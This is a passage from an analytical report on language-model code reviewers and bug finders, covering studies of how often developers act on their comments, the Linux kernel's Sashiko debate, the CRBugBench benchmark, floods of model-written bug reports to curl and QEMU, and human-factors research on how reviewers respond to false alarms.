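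A fixed rule also lets reviewers narrow their own checks. Developers in Nichols's study often said that their inspections became more focused because the tools had already removed certain kinds of defect. That is reasonable when a tool reliably finds every instance of a simple pattern. A model that flags a unit error on one pass may miss it on the next, so reviewers still have to check the units themselves.

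## Language-model reviewers and bug finders in working software projects

Many software projects now use a language model to comment on proposed code changes, much as Tricorder and Infer did. In public projects, researchers can compare these comments with later edits to count how often a comment led to a change. Other reports come from outsiders, who run a model on a project's code and send the maintainers whatever it finds. A team can retune or remove its own tool, but it has little control over what outsiders send.

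### Comments that led to code changes

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 review tools that projects can add to their GitHub repositories. They found 22,326 comments from these tools in 178 established repositories. For the main analysis, they kept only English comments on changes that the project eventually merged, which left 4,486 comments from four tools. They compared these with 1,166 human comments from the same repositories and periods.

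Two language models did most of the judging. GPT-4.1 decided whether a comment contained a specific suggestion, and o3-mini then compared the reviewed code with the merged version to see whether the developer had followed the suggestion. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the two models were about 92% accurate at identifying which ones developers had acted on. In 65% of all cases, the file had not changed after the comment, so o3-mini had no edits to misjudge.

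| Who wrote the comment | Comments | No specific suggestion | Led to a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 713 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| People | 1,166 | 19.6% | 60.0% |

About 6% of the four tools' comments led to a change, so developers received roughly 16 comments for each one they acted on. With code-review-gpt, they received about 110. The percentages in the last column are shares of all comments, although the paper's discussion describes them as shares of valid comments. Counting only comments with a specific suggestion raises ai-pr-reviewer's rate to about 25% and the human rate to about 75%.

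The tools ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so their rates are a poor guide to current ones. A better model helped. Developers acted on 5.5% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's specific suggestions from GPT-3.5 models and 16.4% of those from GPT-4 models. But they acted on only 1.1% of specific suggestions from code-review-gpt, which used GPT-4 models throughout, so the design of the tool evidently matters too. CodeRabbit's tool ties each comment to particular lines, and its prompt includes more than 400 words of instructions to be specific. ChatGPT-CodeReview uses a short, generic prompt and posts one comment per file. Tools with little context often posted comments stating that they could not suggest much without more context, and developers still had to open and read these.

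Developers acted on 23.2% of the tools' specific suggestions when more than half of the comment was code, and on 4.2% when it contained no code. They acted on 12.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's suggestions when the project ran the tool only under a set condition, such as a developer adding a label, and on 6.8% when it ran automatically. Sun and colleagues suggest that a lot of unrequested feedback makes developers less willing to respond. That fits the experience with static analysis, but a developer who asks for a review may already be more willing to change the code.

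Authors with at most 124 earlier commits to the project acted on 16.1% of specific suggestions from the tools, while the most experienced group acted on 3.3%. Experienced authors may make fewer of the mistakes that these tools can detect, or they may recognise useless comments faster. The study can't separate these explanations. Its sample is also rather narrow, because the language filter removed about three quarters of the eligible comments, most of them in Korean.

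### What an "acted on" rate hides

An "acted on" rate is the share of comments that developers followed with a matching change. Its denominator includes comments that developers silently ignored, which Google's click counts leave out. Subtracting this rate from one does not give a false-alarm rate. As with Amazon's fix rate, developers may have agreed with some comments without making a matching change, and a comment that only summarises the code makes no claim that could be false.

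Sun and colleagues counted only merged changes, so their data leave out the successes where a comment exposed a flaw so serious that the author abandoned the change.

Some of the gap between the human rate of 60% and the rates for tools probably reflects a difference in authority rather than quality. A human reviewer can usually hold up a change until the author responds, whereas an author can dismiss an automated comment without offending anyone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, point out that code authors accept some nitpicks from colleagues because of social dynamics.

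Bad advice can also count as a success in this rate. In one exchange that Sun and colleagues describe, CodeRabbit's tool suggested testing that a thinned-out dataset kept exactly the same first and last timestamps as the original. After a senior developer objected that rounding would make this check fail, the tool proposed a version with a small tolerance, which the developer accepted. A less experienced author might have accepted the first version, and that would also have counted as "acted on".

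*Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2025) is an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes). According to Yang and colleagues, the developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported that some were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

The longer closing time is hard to interpret. Developers may have spent the extra hours fixing real bugs, as intended, or they may have spent them reading and refuting bad comments or making changes that improved nothing. In the second case, the "acted on" rate makes the tool look less burdensome than it was. The kind of work going through review may also have changed. To tell these explanations apart, a team would have to record how long developers spent on the comments they dismissed and what came of the ones they followed.

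### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have been arguing publicly since March 2026 about Sashiko, a tool that Roman Gushchin of Google announced. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch (proposed change) sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. Stoakes (2026), a kernel maintainer, quotes the announcement in his reply, *Re: Introduce Sashiko*.

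Sashiko reviews a patch in seven stages, each with its own focus, such as the patch's overall goal, memory management, locking or security. Later stages merge duplicate findings, weigh each finding against the reasons for dismissing it, and try to discard false positives before the system writes an email to the developers. The project's description, Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, reports that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on the last 1,000 kernel commits labelled as fixes for earlier mistakes. Gushchin wrote that the figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months before the announcement.

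These figures are self-reported, but the test was demanding because the bugs were real and nobody had filtered out the difficult ones. The same page describes the result as "in some sense" already above the human level, since human reviewers had let all of these bugs through. This comparison is unfair to the reviewers. The test included only bugs that needed a later fix, which excluded any that reviewers caught before the patch was accepted, so the reviewers would have scored zero however good they were.

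The evidence for the false-positive figure is much weaker. The project's description puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and places most of those cases in a grey zone. It doesn't state whether this is a share of comments, reviews or sound patches. Gushchin acknowledged that false positives were much harder to measure than recall and that the project badly needed better benchmarks for them. He suggested using a vetted set of perfect commits. Stoakes doubted that the kernel contained any, and was certain that none of his own would qualify. Dong's experience with supposedly clean research packages suggests that this doubt was reasonable.

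#### A hit rate per review or per comment

Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko mandatory for work on the kernel's memory management, has cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a personal analysis by a Microsoft employee, reports Stoakes's objection that this figure is per review and that the rate for individual comments is therefore lower.

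The hit rate per review can be much higher than the hit rate per comment. Suppose Sashiko reviews ten patches and makes four comments on each, and six of the reviews each contain one comment about a real bug. The hit rate is 60% per review, but only 6 of the 40 comments, or 15%, describe a real bug. Someone can use the per-review rate to decide whether to open a review, but needs the per-comment rate if they have to answer every comment.

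*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* looked for two sources of unwanted comments: remarks about code that the patch had not changed, and findings that Sashiko had already raised. Both kinds of comment may be correct, but an author who only wanted to fix one function may still resent a list of old problems in the rest of the file.

#### Two maintainers, opposite estimates

By May, Sashiko was sending reviews by email, and one of them carried a "Reviewed-by" tag, which kernel reviewers use to vouch for a patch. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected that only a person can make such a statement and added that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that roughly 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true. He said he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews and had seen it find many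 real bugs in patches that people had already approved.

Neither man gave a count, so these are impressions, and both could be roughly accurate. They are responsible for different parts of the kernel, and Gushchin had warned in March that only some parts had good prompts. The two may also have defined false positives differently. For FindBugs, a change in definition was enough to move the rate from 1% to 90%.

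Kozlowski had by then stopped reading the reviews and sent in a patch to stop receiving them, so he won't notice if the tool improves. Coverity's customers reacted in much the same way to tools they thought too noisy.

The tag raises a separate problem because Sashiko missed nearly half of the bugs in its own developers' test. Laurent Pinchart, a third participant, wrote that he would not take such a tag to mean a patch was ready. He also thought that authors should not be forced to act on automated reviews.

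#### Whether a false alarm is a pure loss

Pinchart also argued that inexperienced human reviewers make useless comments too, but they get better, and the project needs them. A bot produces comments on a much larger scale and doesn't learn from the replies. A similar argument took place on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, under mirabilos's comment *Everyone insane or what?* (2026). Paolo Bonzini, a developer, wrote that most of the colleagues he had talked to found the false-positive rate acceptable, and that checking Sashiko's comments took about as much effort as answering a maintainer's. He argued that human reviewers have false positives too, but people call them questions. Another developer replied that answering a person's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, while a tool's false positives are "pure loss".

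Bonzini disagreed, because a mistaken report can show that the code needs an explanatory comment. He gave an example from his own patches, where Sashiko described a failure that could not happen in the current code but might become possible later. This is a fair defence of some false alarms, mainly those about code that also confuses people, but the developer still has to work out that the report is wrong before learning anything from it.

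Bonzini's recommendation was also narrower than Morton's. He thought the reports were worth reading for developers submitting complex changes, who could use a second opinion before asking for a maintainer's time, but not yet for maintainers. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own recent patch sets. The developer who wrote a patch is better placed to judge a finding quickly, and maintainers have less time to spare.

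In the exchange around Paf's comment *False positive identification rate* (2026), one reader worried that developers would believe false alarms. A tool could catch half of the bugs in a patch and still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to introduce new bugs. Measuring the share of known bugs caught would not reveal this. Paf thought the worry was overblown, because he had not yet seen Sashiko firmly report a bug that wasn't one. Its errors tended to be in more tentative comments, often about code that was hard to read. If that held generally, developers could use the wording of a comment to decide how much to trust it, but this is one user's experience.

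#### A limited trial

The developers of ext4, one of the kernel's file systems, began with a trial period in which Sashiko sent its reviews only to each patch's author and the maintainer. Tso (2026) writes in the same thread that people found the false-positive rate acceptable, so the group decided to have the reviews copied to its whole mailing list. He compares this with an automated testing service from Intel, whose reports kernel developers had accepted for years because they were useful and contained little noise.

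The trial did not produce a published rate, but it measured whether the people who receive the comments on one part of the kernel want to keep receiving them, which Sashiko's own figures don't cover. It also limited the damage if they had not wanted to. Stoakes had asked for a similar delay in March. He was already using the website to find bugs in his own patches, but he wanted fewer false positives before the reviews were emailed. The same findings are easier to tolerate on a page that a developer chooses to open than in email.

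### A benchmark that scores only the bugs found

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published CRBugBench, a larger test of how many bugs such tools find. Its public part contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source repositories. Each change introduced a bug that a person confirmed. In half the cases, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, someone reported it afterwards, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced it. This mixture is fairer to human reviewers than Sashiko's test because it includes bugs they caught.

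The auditor gets the repository as it stood at the time and a description of the change, but no indication that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug. The best auditor, Claude Opus 5, had a match among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, scored 47.7% overall.

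These percentages measure recall, and the test cannot produce a false-alarm rate. Every change in it contains a bug, so auditors are never tested on sound changes. The judges also compare each finding only with the known bug, so an auditor that lists that bug and four invented ones gets the same score as an auditor that lists that bug and four other real ones.

In the published results, Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of about 6.3 findings per change, and the known bug was among the first ten in 77.3% of cases. If one finding matched in each of those cases, only about 12% of all its findings described the known bug. The other 88% could be real bugs that nobody had recorded, trivial remarks or mistakes, so the model's precision could be anywhere from about 12% to nearly 100%.

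Yang and colleagues state that they measure how many known bugs an auditor finds, not how useful its review is overall. They had good reason to leave the other findings unscored. Earlier benchmarks treated human comments as the answer key, so they penalised auditors for valid findings that the reviewers had missed. Scoring precision properly would require people to check thousands of extra findings by hand.

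#### The price of a longer list

The omission matters most when a team uses the benchmark to choose a prompt. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged auditors to be more comprehensive. They recommend it as the most cost-effective improvement, counting only the price of running the model, although they found little or no benefit for Claude Opus 5. The table adds the burden on the reader, averaged over the two kinds of bug.

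| Auditor | Extra findings per 100 changes | Extra known bugs in the first ten findings | Extra findings per extra known bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 150 | 6.8 | About 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 378 | 1.4 | About 270 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the longer list may well be worth reading, particularly as some of the other extra findings could also be real. It seems not to be worth reading with Claude Opus 5 unless most of the extra findings are useful. Recall rises slightly in both cases, but the score doesn't reflect that one team would have far more to read than the other.

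Counting only the first few findings partly accounts for the reader's time. For Claude Opus 5, the first finding matched the known bug in about 42% of cases and one of the first three did in about 63%, and stopping after three instead of five would lower the match rate by less than nine percentage points. Good ranking can therefore let reviewers read less without missing many more known bugs. But reviewers also have to read the top findings when the change is sound, and CRBugBench can't show what those findings would be.

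The results suggest that some findings will mislead developers. Across six leading models, the auditor opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported a finding about that file in 80.2%, but it described the bug itself in only 56.2%. In roughly a quarter of runs, the developer would have received a comment about the right file that missed the known bug. A developer who refuted the comment and moved on would leave the bug in place.

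The results also support keeping human reviewers. The auditors' recall was up to 25.5% lower on 800 further changes from two private company repositories, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. On the public changes, people had caught half of the bugs before merging. Together, they and the best auditor would have caught 82.1%.

### Reports from outsiders

Many companies and projects pay outsiders bounties for finding security flaws, which also creates an incentive problem. Someone who uses a language model to look for flaws can easily send many reports and collect a bounty if one is right, while the maintainers have to check the rest.

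The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, at first received reports of bugs that language models had invented. The project later stopped paying bounties for bug reports. By April 2026 most of the reports were sound, but there were so many that they still strained the team. The improvement can't all be credited to ending the bounties, because the models were also getting better at the time.

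*Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a sharp rise, starting around March 2026, in issues reported to QEMU, a program that emulates computers and runs virtual machines. Bennée, a QEMU developer, connects the rise with language models' new level of skill at diagnosing security problems. A volunteer used to manage the email address for security reports. That became unsustainable, and in June the project moved the reports to its ordinary bug tracker, with a setting that hides them from the public, so that more people could share the sorting.

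QEMU still receives worthless reports. In the record case, one person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 20 hours. Bennée writes that such reports have become more plausible and harder to identify, and that the developers have debated how much effort to spend on them because a genuine problem might be hidden among them. The remaining false alarms now take maintainers longer to handle because they are too well written to dismiss at a glance.

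#### Long reports

QEMU had repeatedly changed its bug-report forms to get more detail. Language models fill in those forms readily and often add a long analysis of the cause. One report about migration (moving a running virtual machine to another computer) came to nearly 4,000 words and included a program written to alter the data in transit. Reading the report once at 240 words a minute takes about 17 minutes.

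The point turned out to be that someone who tampers with the data can make the receiving program abort. Bennée found the text persuasive but could not tell whether this was critical, and he expected that a migration expert would have to decide. The observation may be entirely correct, but it took time to find the claim in the text and work out whether it mattered.

He asks people who use these tools to disclose it, to cut passages that speculate or add nothing, and to rewrite elaborate test programs with QEMU's existing test framework. He would also like them to propose a fix, because a patch often explains a problem more clearly than a written description. Each request moves some of the work back to the person who ran the model. QEMU is experimenting with language models to sort incoming reports and send them to the right developer, but a person still has to assess each one.

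#### Duplicates

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, has raised the problem of duplicate reports. When several people use similar models to check the same code, they are likely to find some of the same bugs. Even if every report of a bug is accurate, maintainers learn almost nothing new after the first.

Confidentiality makes duplicate reports harder to avoid. QEMU has good reason to hide its security reports from everyone outside the project, but a second reporter then can't check whether somebody has already reported the same bug. Only the maintainers can match the reports, which can be slow when two models describe the same fault in different words or trace it to different lines of code.

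#### What remains when the reports are right

An invented example shows how the burden can grow while false alarms decline. Suppose a project gets 50 reports a month, 10% of them sound, and a maintainer needs half an hour to judge each one. That takes 25 hours, including 22.5 on false alarms. Later the project gets 200 reports a month, 90% of them sound. False alarms now take only 10 hours, but judging all the reports takes 100, and the project has 180 sound reports to deal with instead of 5. If a third of the sound reports are duplicates, and each also takes half an hour to recognise, they alone take 30 hours, three times as long as the false alarms.

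This auditor's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, has improved enormously by any ordinary measure. The maintainers may still be worse off in the short run, because their workload also depends on how many reports arrive, how many are duplicates and how long each takes to understand. Their users will benefit if the maintainers manage to fix the bugs.

A remedy for one of these problems may do little for the others. GitHub requires a working proof with a bug report, which should stop most invented bugs before anyone spends time on them. This would help less with QEMU's current difficulties, because reports there usually come with at least a test case and a command to run it, and for the 4,000-word report the maintainers had to read the test program too. Requiring proof also doesn't prevent duplicates, since two people can send working proofs of the same bug. A freeze on bounties,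 such as Google's in October 2026, reduces the incentive to send any reports, including good ones.

A proof also doesn't show whether a bug deserves attention. One major component of QEMU translates programs written for other types of processor. Its developers never designed it to withstand attack, and the project excludes it from its security guarantees, so a model can find real faults there that are outside the scope of a security report. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern parts of the project that have too few maintainers. The project has sorted those reports, but Bennée doubts that anyone will look at them further. Under Google's definition, they would then all count as effective false positives, even if all of them are correct.

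## How reviewers respond to false alarms

Kozlowski stopped reading Sashiko's reviews because he thought most of its findings were wrong, while Roeck trusted them more than human reviews. Either reaction can be reasonable or excessive. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured both in laboratory tasks with alarms. Experiments on automated reviews of code and research are fewer and newer, and most measured something slightly different from these reactions.

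### Alarms that are usually wrong

People respond more slowly to an alarm that has often been false, and some stop responding altogether, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that response times rose as a warning system became less precise, meaning that a larger share of its warnings were false.

A delay of a few seconds matters in a cockpit but not in a research audit, where the equivalent problem is a flag that goes unread for weeks while a team builds on the faulty result.

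Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. If 30% of the alarms were true, such a person would answer roughly 30% of all alarms. The remaining 10% or so of subjects answered either every alarm or none.

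Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike. Each check then takes the same effort and has the same chance of finding a real problem, so either all of them are worth making or none are. The minority who answered every alarm or none had a better strategy, provided they chose correctly between the two.

If the auditor has recall r and precision q, a reviewer who uses matching opens a random share q of the flags and finds a share rq of all the errors. The table shows the results for 1,000 experiments, 50 of them faulty. The first two rows use the rates that Dong measured on scientific code, and the last keeps the recall of a single reading but lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5%.

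| Auditor | Flags | Precision | Errors found if the reviewer checks every flag | Errors found if the reviewer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 219 | 14% | 31 | 4.3 |
| Eight readings | 378 | 10% | 36 | 3.5 |
| One reading, 0.5% false positives | 36 | 87% | 31 | 27 |

Eight readings catch more errors than one but make each flag less reliable, so a reviewer who opens flags at a rate matching their reliability finds slightly fewer errors. Cutting the false alarms raises the number the reviewer finds from about 4 to 27, even though the auditor detects no additional errors. A false alarm therefore takes time to check and can also make the reviewer less likely to open the next flag.

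Real reviewers should do better than the table suggests, because they can read each finding and skip the implausible ones without investigating them. This helps less when false findings look like true ones, as they often did in the Agents4Science audits.

### What false alarms do to trust in a pass

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions while it is silent. A reviewer complies with an auditor by investigating its flags and relies on it by not checking the items it passes.

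*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while an aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did.

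If research reviewers react in the same way, they would lose trust in a noisy auditor's passes as well as its flags. They would be right to doubt its passes if it is noisy because it misreads files, since it may well be missing errors too. But if it merely has a low threshold for raising a flag, its passes deserve slightly more trust. With the rates in the table, 2.5% of the experiments passed after one reading contain an error, compared with 2.2% of those passed after eight readings, which produce more false alarms.

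Doubting a pass is also less harmful in research than in the students' task, where extra monitoring took attention away from tracking. Dong's auditor missed more than a third of the defective programs on a single reading, so a reviewer who rechecks some of the passed work may find defects. But the reviewer may have already used up the available time on false flags.

Reviewers also learn about false alarms more readily than missed errors, because investigating a flag shows whether it was false, while a missed error stays hidden unless somebody looks for it. If 5% of experiments were faulty and Dong's auditor read each one once, a reviewer would have to check about 41 passed experiments, on average, to find one missed error. But almost any handful of flags would include a false alarm. A reviewer could easily conclude that the auditor's only fault is that it raises too many false alarms.

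### When the thing to be found is rare

A reviewer who checks a flag can still miss a real error. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images of everyday objects. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who rarely find anything decide more quickly that nothing is there.

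For a reviewer checking flags, precision is the equivalent of prevalence. At 14% precision, about six of every seven flags are false alarms. If the reviewer missed 16% of the real errors, as the searchers did at a similar prevalence, they would wrongly dismiss about five of the 31 correct flags, and the time spent checking those five would also be wasted.

Applying these findings about visual search to reviewers of automated audits is a large extrapolation. The searchers had no indication of where in a picture a tool might be, whereas an audit finding usually names a file and a line, which should make a real error easier to recognise. But deciding whether a line of analysis code is wrong takes more thought than recognising a hammer, and a tired reviewer can find more reasons to dismiss a real error.

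The same reasoning applies in reverse when the auditor is rarely wrong. At 98% precision, a reviewer who checks every flag finds, on average, one false alarm in 50. Checking begins to seem pointless, and the reviewer may start forwarding findings without reading them closely. Some of those findings will be wrong, and whoever receives them may change code that was already correct.

Frequent false alarms can therefore lead reviewers to dismiss an auditor's warnings, while rare ones can lead them to accept its findings without checking them. The laboratory results make both plausible in research audits but don't show how often either happens. Finding that out requires observing people as they use automated reviews.

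### Developers who started from a model's review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted a total of 48 problems. Most of the problems concerned structure or documentation, and the rest were functional defects.

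Each developer worked under up to three conditions. In one, they reviewed the program unaided. In another, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or extend. In the third, they started from a review that described every planted problem and nothing else. To simulate a future auditor that makes no mistakes, the researchers wrote this third review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

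| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review supplied (mean) | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that the developer kept (mean) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more problems than those who worked alone, but they found no more of the planted problems. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the extra ones found by unaided developers 1.8, and the extra ones from GPT-4 1.6. One of GPT-4's low-rated remarks suggested adding comments to code that was fairly clear. GPT-4 also missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user asked for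 hexadecimal (base 16).

These results call for some caution because the experiment was small. GPT-4's review had almost exactly zero estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted problem, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anything from halving the odds to doubling them. The two severity raters also agreed only moderately with each other.

#### Where the developers looked

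The GPT-4 reviews already contained an average of 42% of the planted problems, and the developers added few others, even though people working alone found about half. If the developer and the model had searched independently, together they would have found roughly 71%. Some of the gap is to be expected, since problems that are hard for a model may also be hard for a person. But Tufano and colleagues also found that developers concentrated on the lines the supplied review mentioned.

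The effect is clearest when the reviews are pooled. The unaided developers together commented on 484 different lines, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in either condition, so the total was lower because more reviewers commented on the same lines. A team that assigns two reviewers to a risky change to get two independent opinions may get closer to one and a half if both start from the same audit.

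This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and it happened with an auditor that missed more than half of the planted problems. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. This should keep the reviewer's search independent, but they did not test it and acknowledge that it would save no time.

#### Whether the developers checked what they kept

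On average, developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 had reported. Tufano and colleagues take this to mean that developers considered most of the findings valid. Dividing the mean number kept by the mean number reported gives a lower figure, 81%, probably because the 89% is an average across reviews, with short and long ones counted equally.

The high rate at which developers kept findings does not show that the findings were valid, because nobody independently judged whether each one was correct, only how severe it was. Developers may have kept them because the auditor was accurate, because they accepted whatever they were given, or because the findings were too minor to bother disputing.

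The times are some evidence against pure rubber-stamping. Developers could have accepted the perfect review in a few minutes, but the average time was 57 minutes. Reading and writing comments took 17 minutes with the perfect review and 12 without a supplied review, a difference Tufano and colleagues attribute to understanding and double-checking the supplied comments. But these were volunteers in a monitored experiment, using the tool on one or two small programs, and someone who has accepted 500 correct findings at work may behave differently.

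None of the differences in time was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. The safest conclusion is that the automated reviews saved no time, rather than that they added 15 minutes. They did give the code's author more to read, because final reviews based on GPT-4's reviews averaged 28 sentences, compared with 16 for unaided ones.

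A far larger trial at Google also found no time savings. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that in July 2023 the company turned on AutoCommenter, which posts automated comments about coding practices, for a random half of its developers. The tool did not significantly change how long reviews lasted, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they needed. Google concluded that the tool did no harm and gave it to all developers that October. Reviews that received the most comments could still have taken extra work that the averages don't show.

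Yang and colleagues cite the controlled experiment as a caution against trusting model-written reviews too much. Newer models have improved on the group's own benchmark, which suggests that a current model would have found more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did. The perfect-review condition is therefore a better guide to how developers would fare with a current model. In that condition, developers kept nearly everything in the review and so reported nearly all of the planted problems, but they still did not finish sooner.

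### Eight researchers with one hour each

The human study of DiscoveryAgent, whose auditor did very well in the automated test with altered claims, is the closest experiment to a real research audit. Queen and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers an AI-generated paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, and its code. The paper contained 36 planted errors. Language models had proposed 75, but Queen's team removed duplicates, errors rated easy, and errors that nobody could reasonably find in the time.

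All eight participants had the paper and code. Four of them, chosen at random, also had the full research record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it. The other four could search the code for keywords but could not use any AI tools, including code editors with AI features. Each participant had an hour, which they timed themselves.

| | With audit agent | Without AI tools |
|---|---|---|
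| Findings submitted | 33 | 21 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 14 | 1 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 3.50 | 0.25 |

The abstract describes this as 14 times more valid errors. The ratio is right, but "valid" means only that a finding matched the planted list. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the findings with the list without being told which group each came from, and counted a match only if the finding identified the specific altered claim. It ran the comparison five times and gave the same answer every time for 53 of the 54 findings. The researchers settled two findings by hand: the one with inconsistent answers and another whose result conflicted with an earlier assignment.

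This is a reliable way to count planted errors, but it leaves 19 findings from the audit-agent group and 20 from the other group unexplained. The methods describe no check of whether those findings were correct. Some may have been false alarms, and others may have been real errors that nobody planted, which would be unsurprising in a model-written paper about another model's research. The experiment therefore can't show what share of the findings were correct, which is the most important number for a study of false alarms. That share could be anywhere from 42% to 100% in the audit-agent group and from 5% to 100% in the other.

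Queen and colleagues describe one false alarm that a participant caught. The audit agent had reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict it. The agent then distinguished the two quantities involved and withdrew its claim. The participant was checking the agent's report in this case, but the number of false claims that went unchallenged is unknown.

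With only eight people, the study could detect only a very large effect, though this one may be large enough. In the group without AI tools, one person found one planted error and the other three found none. If all four people with the audit agent found more than one, the probability of that split by random assignment alone, assuming the agent had no effect, would be 1 in 70, or 1 in 35 counting splits in either direction. The paper's averages don't show whether all four did. Treating the 54 findings as independent observations would make the result look much stronger than it is, because each person submitted several.

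The comparison group limits the conclusion more than the sample size does. One group had AI help, the research record, and an interface for exploring it, while the other had none of these. The experiment supports the conclusion that all three together help people find planted errors in an hour. It can't show whether DiscoveryAgent's auditor is better than an ordinary coding assistant reading the same code, which is what most researchers would otherwise use.

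Even in the successful group, the average participant found only about a tenth of the planted errors, whereas the auditor found at least 93% in the automated test. The tasks differed, since the automated auditor had to label every claim in a numbered list of 50, while the participants had to decide which parts of a whole paper to ask about. The errors planted for the participants may also have been harder to find. Still, the gap suggests that people can miss errors a good auditor could catch because they don't think to ask about them.

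### The AI Replication Games

A much larger experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), points to the opposite conclusion. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social-science article, look for coding errors and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to let ChatGPT lead with minimal supervision.

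*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* found that human-only teams reproduced the results in 94% of cases, AI-assisted teams in 91%, and AI-led teams in 37%. The difference between the human-only and AI-assisted teams is small enough to be chance. The human-only teams also found more major coding errors. In an earlier version of the paper, they found 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams (p = 0.017) and 1.1 more than the AI-led teams (p < 0.001).

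The articles contained natural errors, such as badly merged datasets and standard errors that did not match the text, so the result is more relevant to real audits than a count of planted errors would be. The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams is less certain than the gap with AI-led teams. These first two groups performed similarly on several other outcomes, and one result with p = 0.017 among several comparisons could be due to chance.

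If the gap is real, false alarms are one possible cause. Teams may have spent part of the day investigating nonexistent errors that ChatGPT reported. They may instead have trusted it when it said a script was fine, or lost time writing prompts and uploading files. Brodeur and colleagues mention misplaced trust as a known problem in working with AI, but the comparison between teams doesn't separate these explanations. The teams that used ChatGPT had to hand in their full conversations, so someone could work out how many false leads it produced and how long the teams followed them.

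Averaging this result with DiscoveryAgent's would be a mistake. The 2024 teams used a general-purpose chatbot that had only the information they gave it, whereas participants in the later DiscoveryAgent study had an agent that could search the whole research record. The human-only teams in the Games also had three people and most of a day, while DiscoveryAgent participants without AI tools worked alone for an hour. AI help is likely to look better when people have too little time to read the code themselves, which will be true of many reviewers of AI-written research.

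### Whether there is a safe range

Coverity's 30% and Google's 10% are upper limits on false alarms. They don't show whether any rate is both low enough that reviewers keep reading the findings and high enough that they keep checking them. Neither company measured whether developers with a very accurate tool began to accept its findings unread.

The laboratory evidence does not support a sharp ceiling either. If people match their responses to an alarm's precision, they ignore more flags as precision falls, but their trust does not suddenly fail at any point. A team can set a limit by deciding how many ignored flags it will accept, but that limit will depend on how serious a missed error would be.

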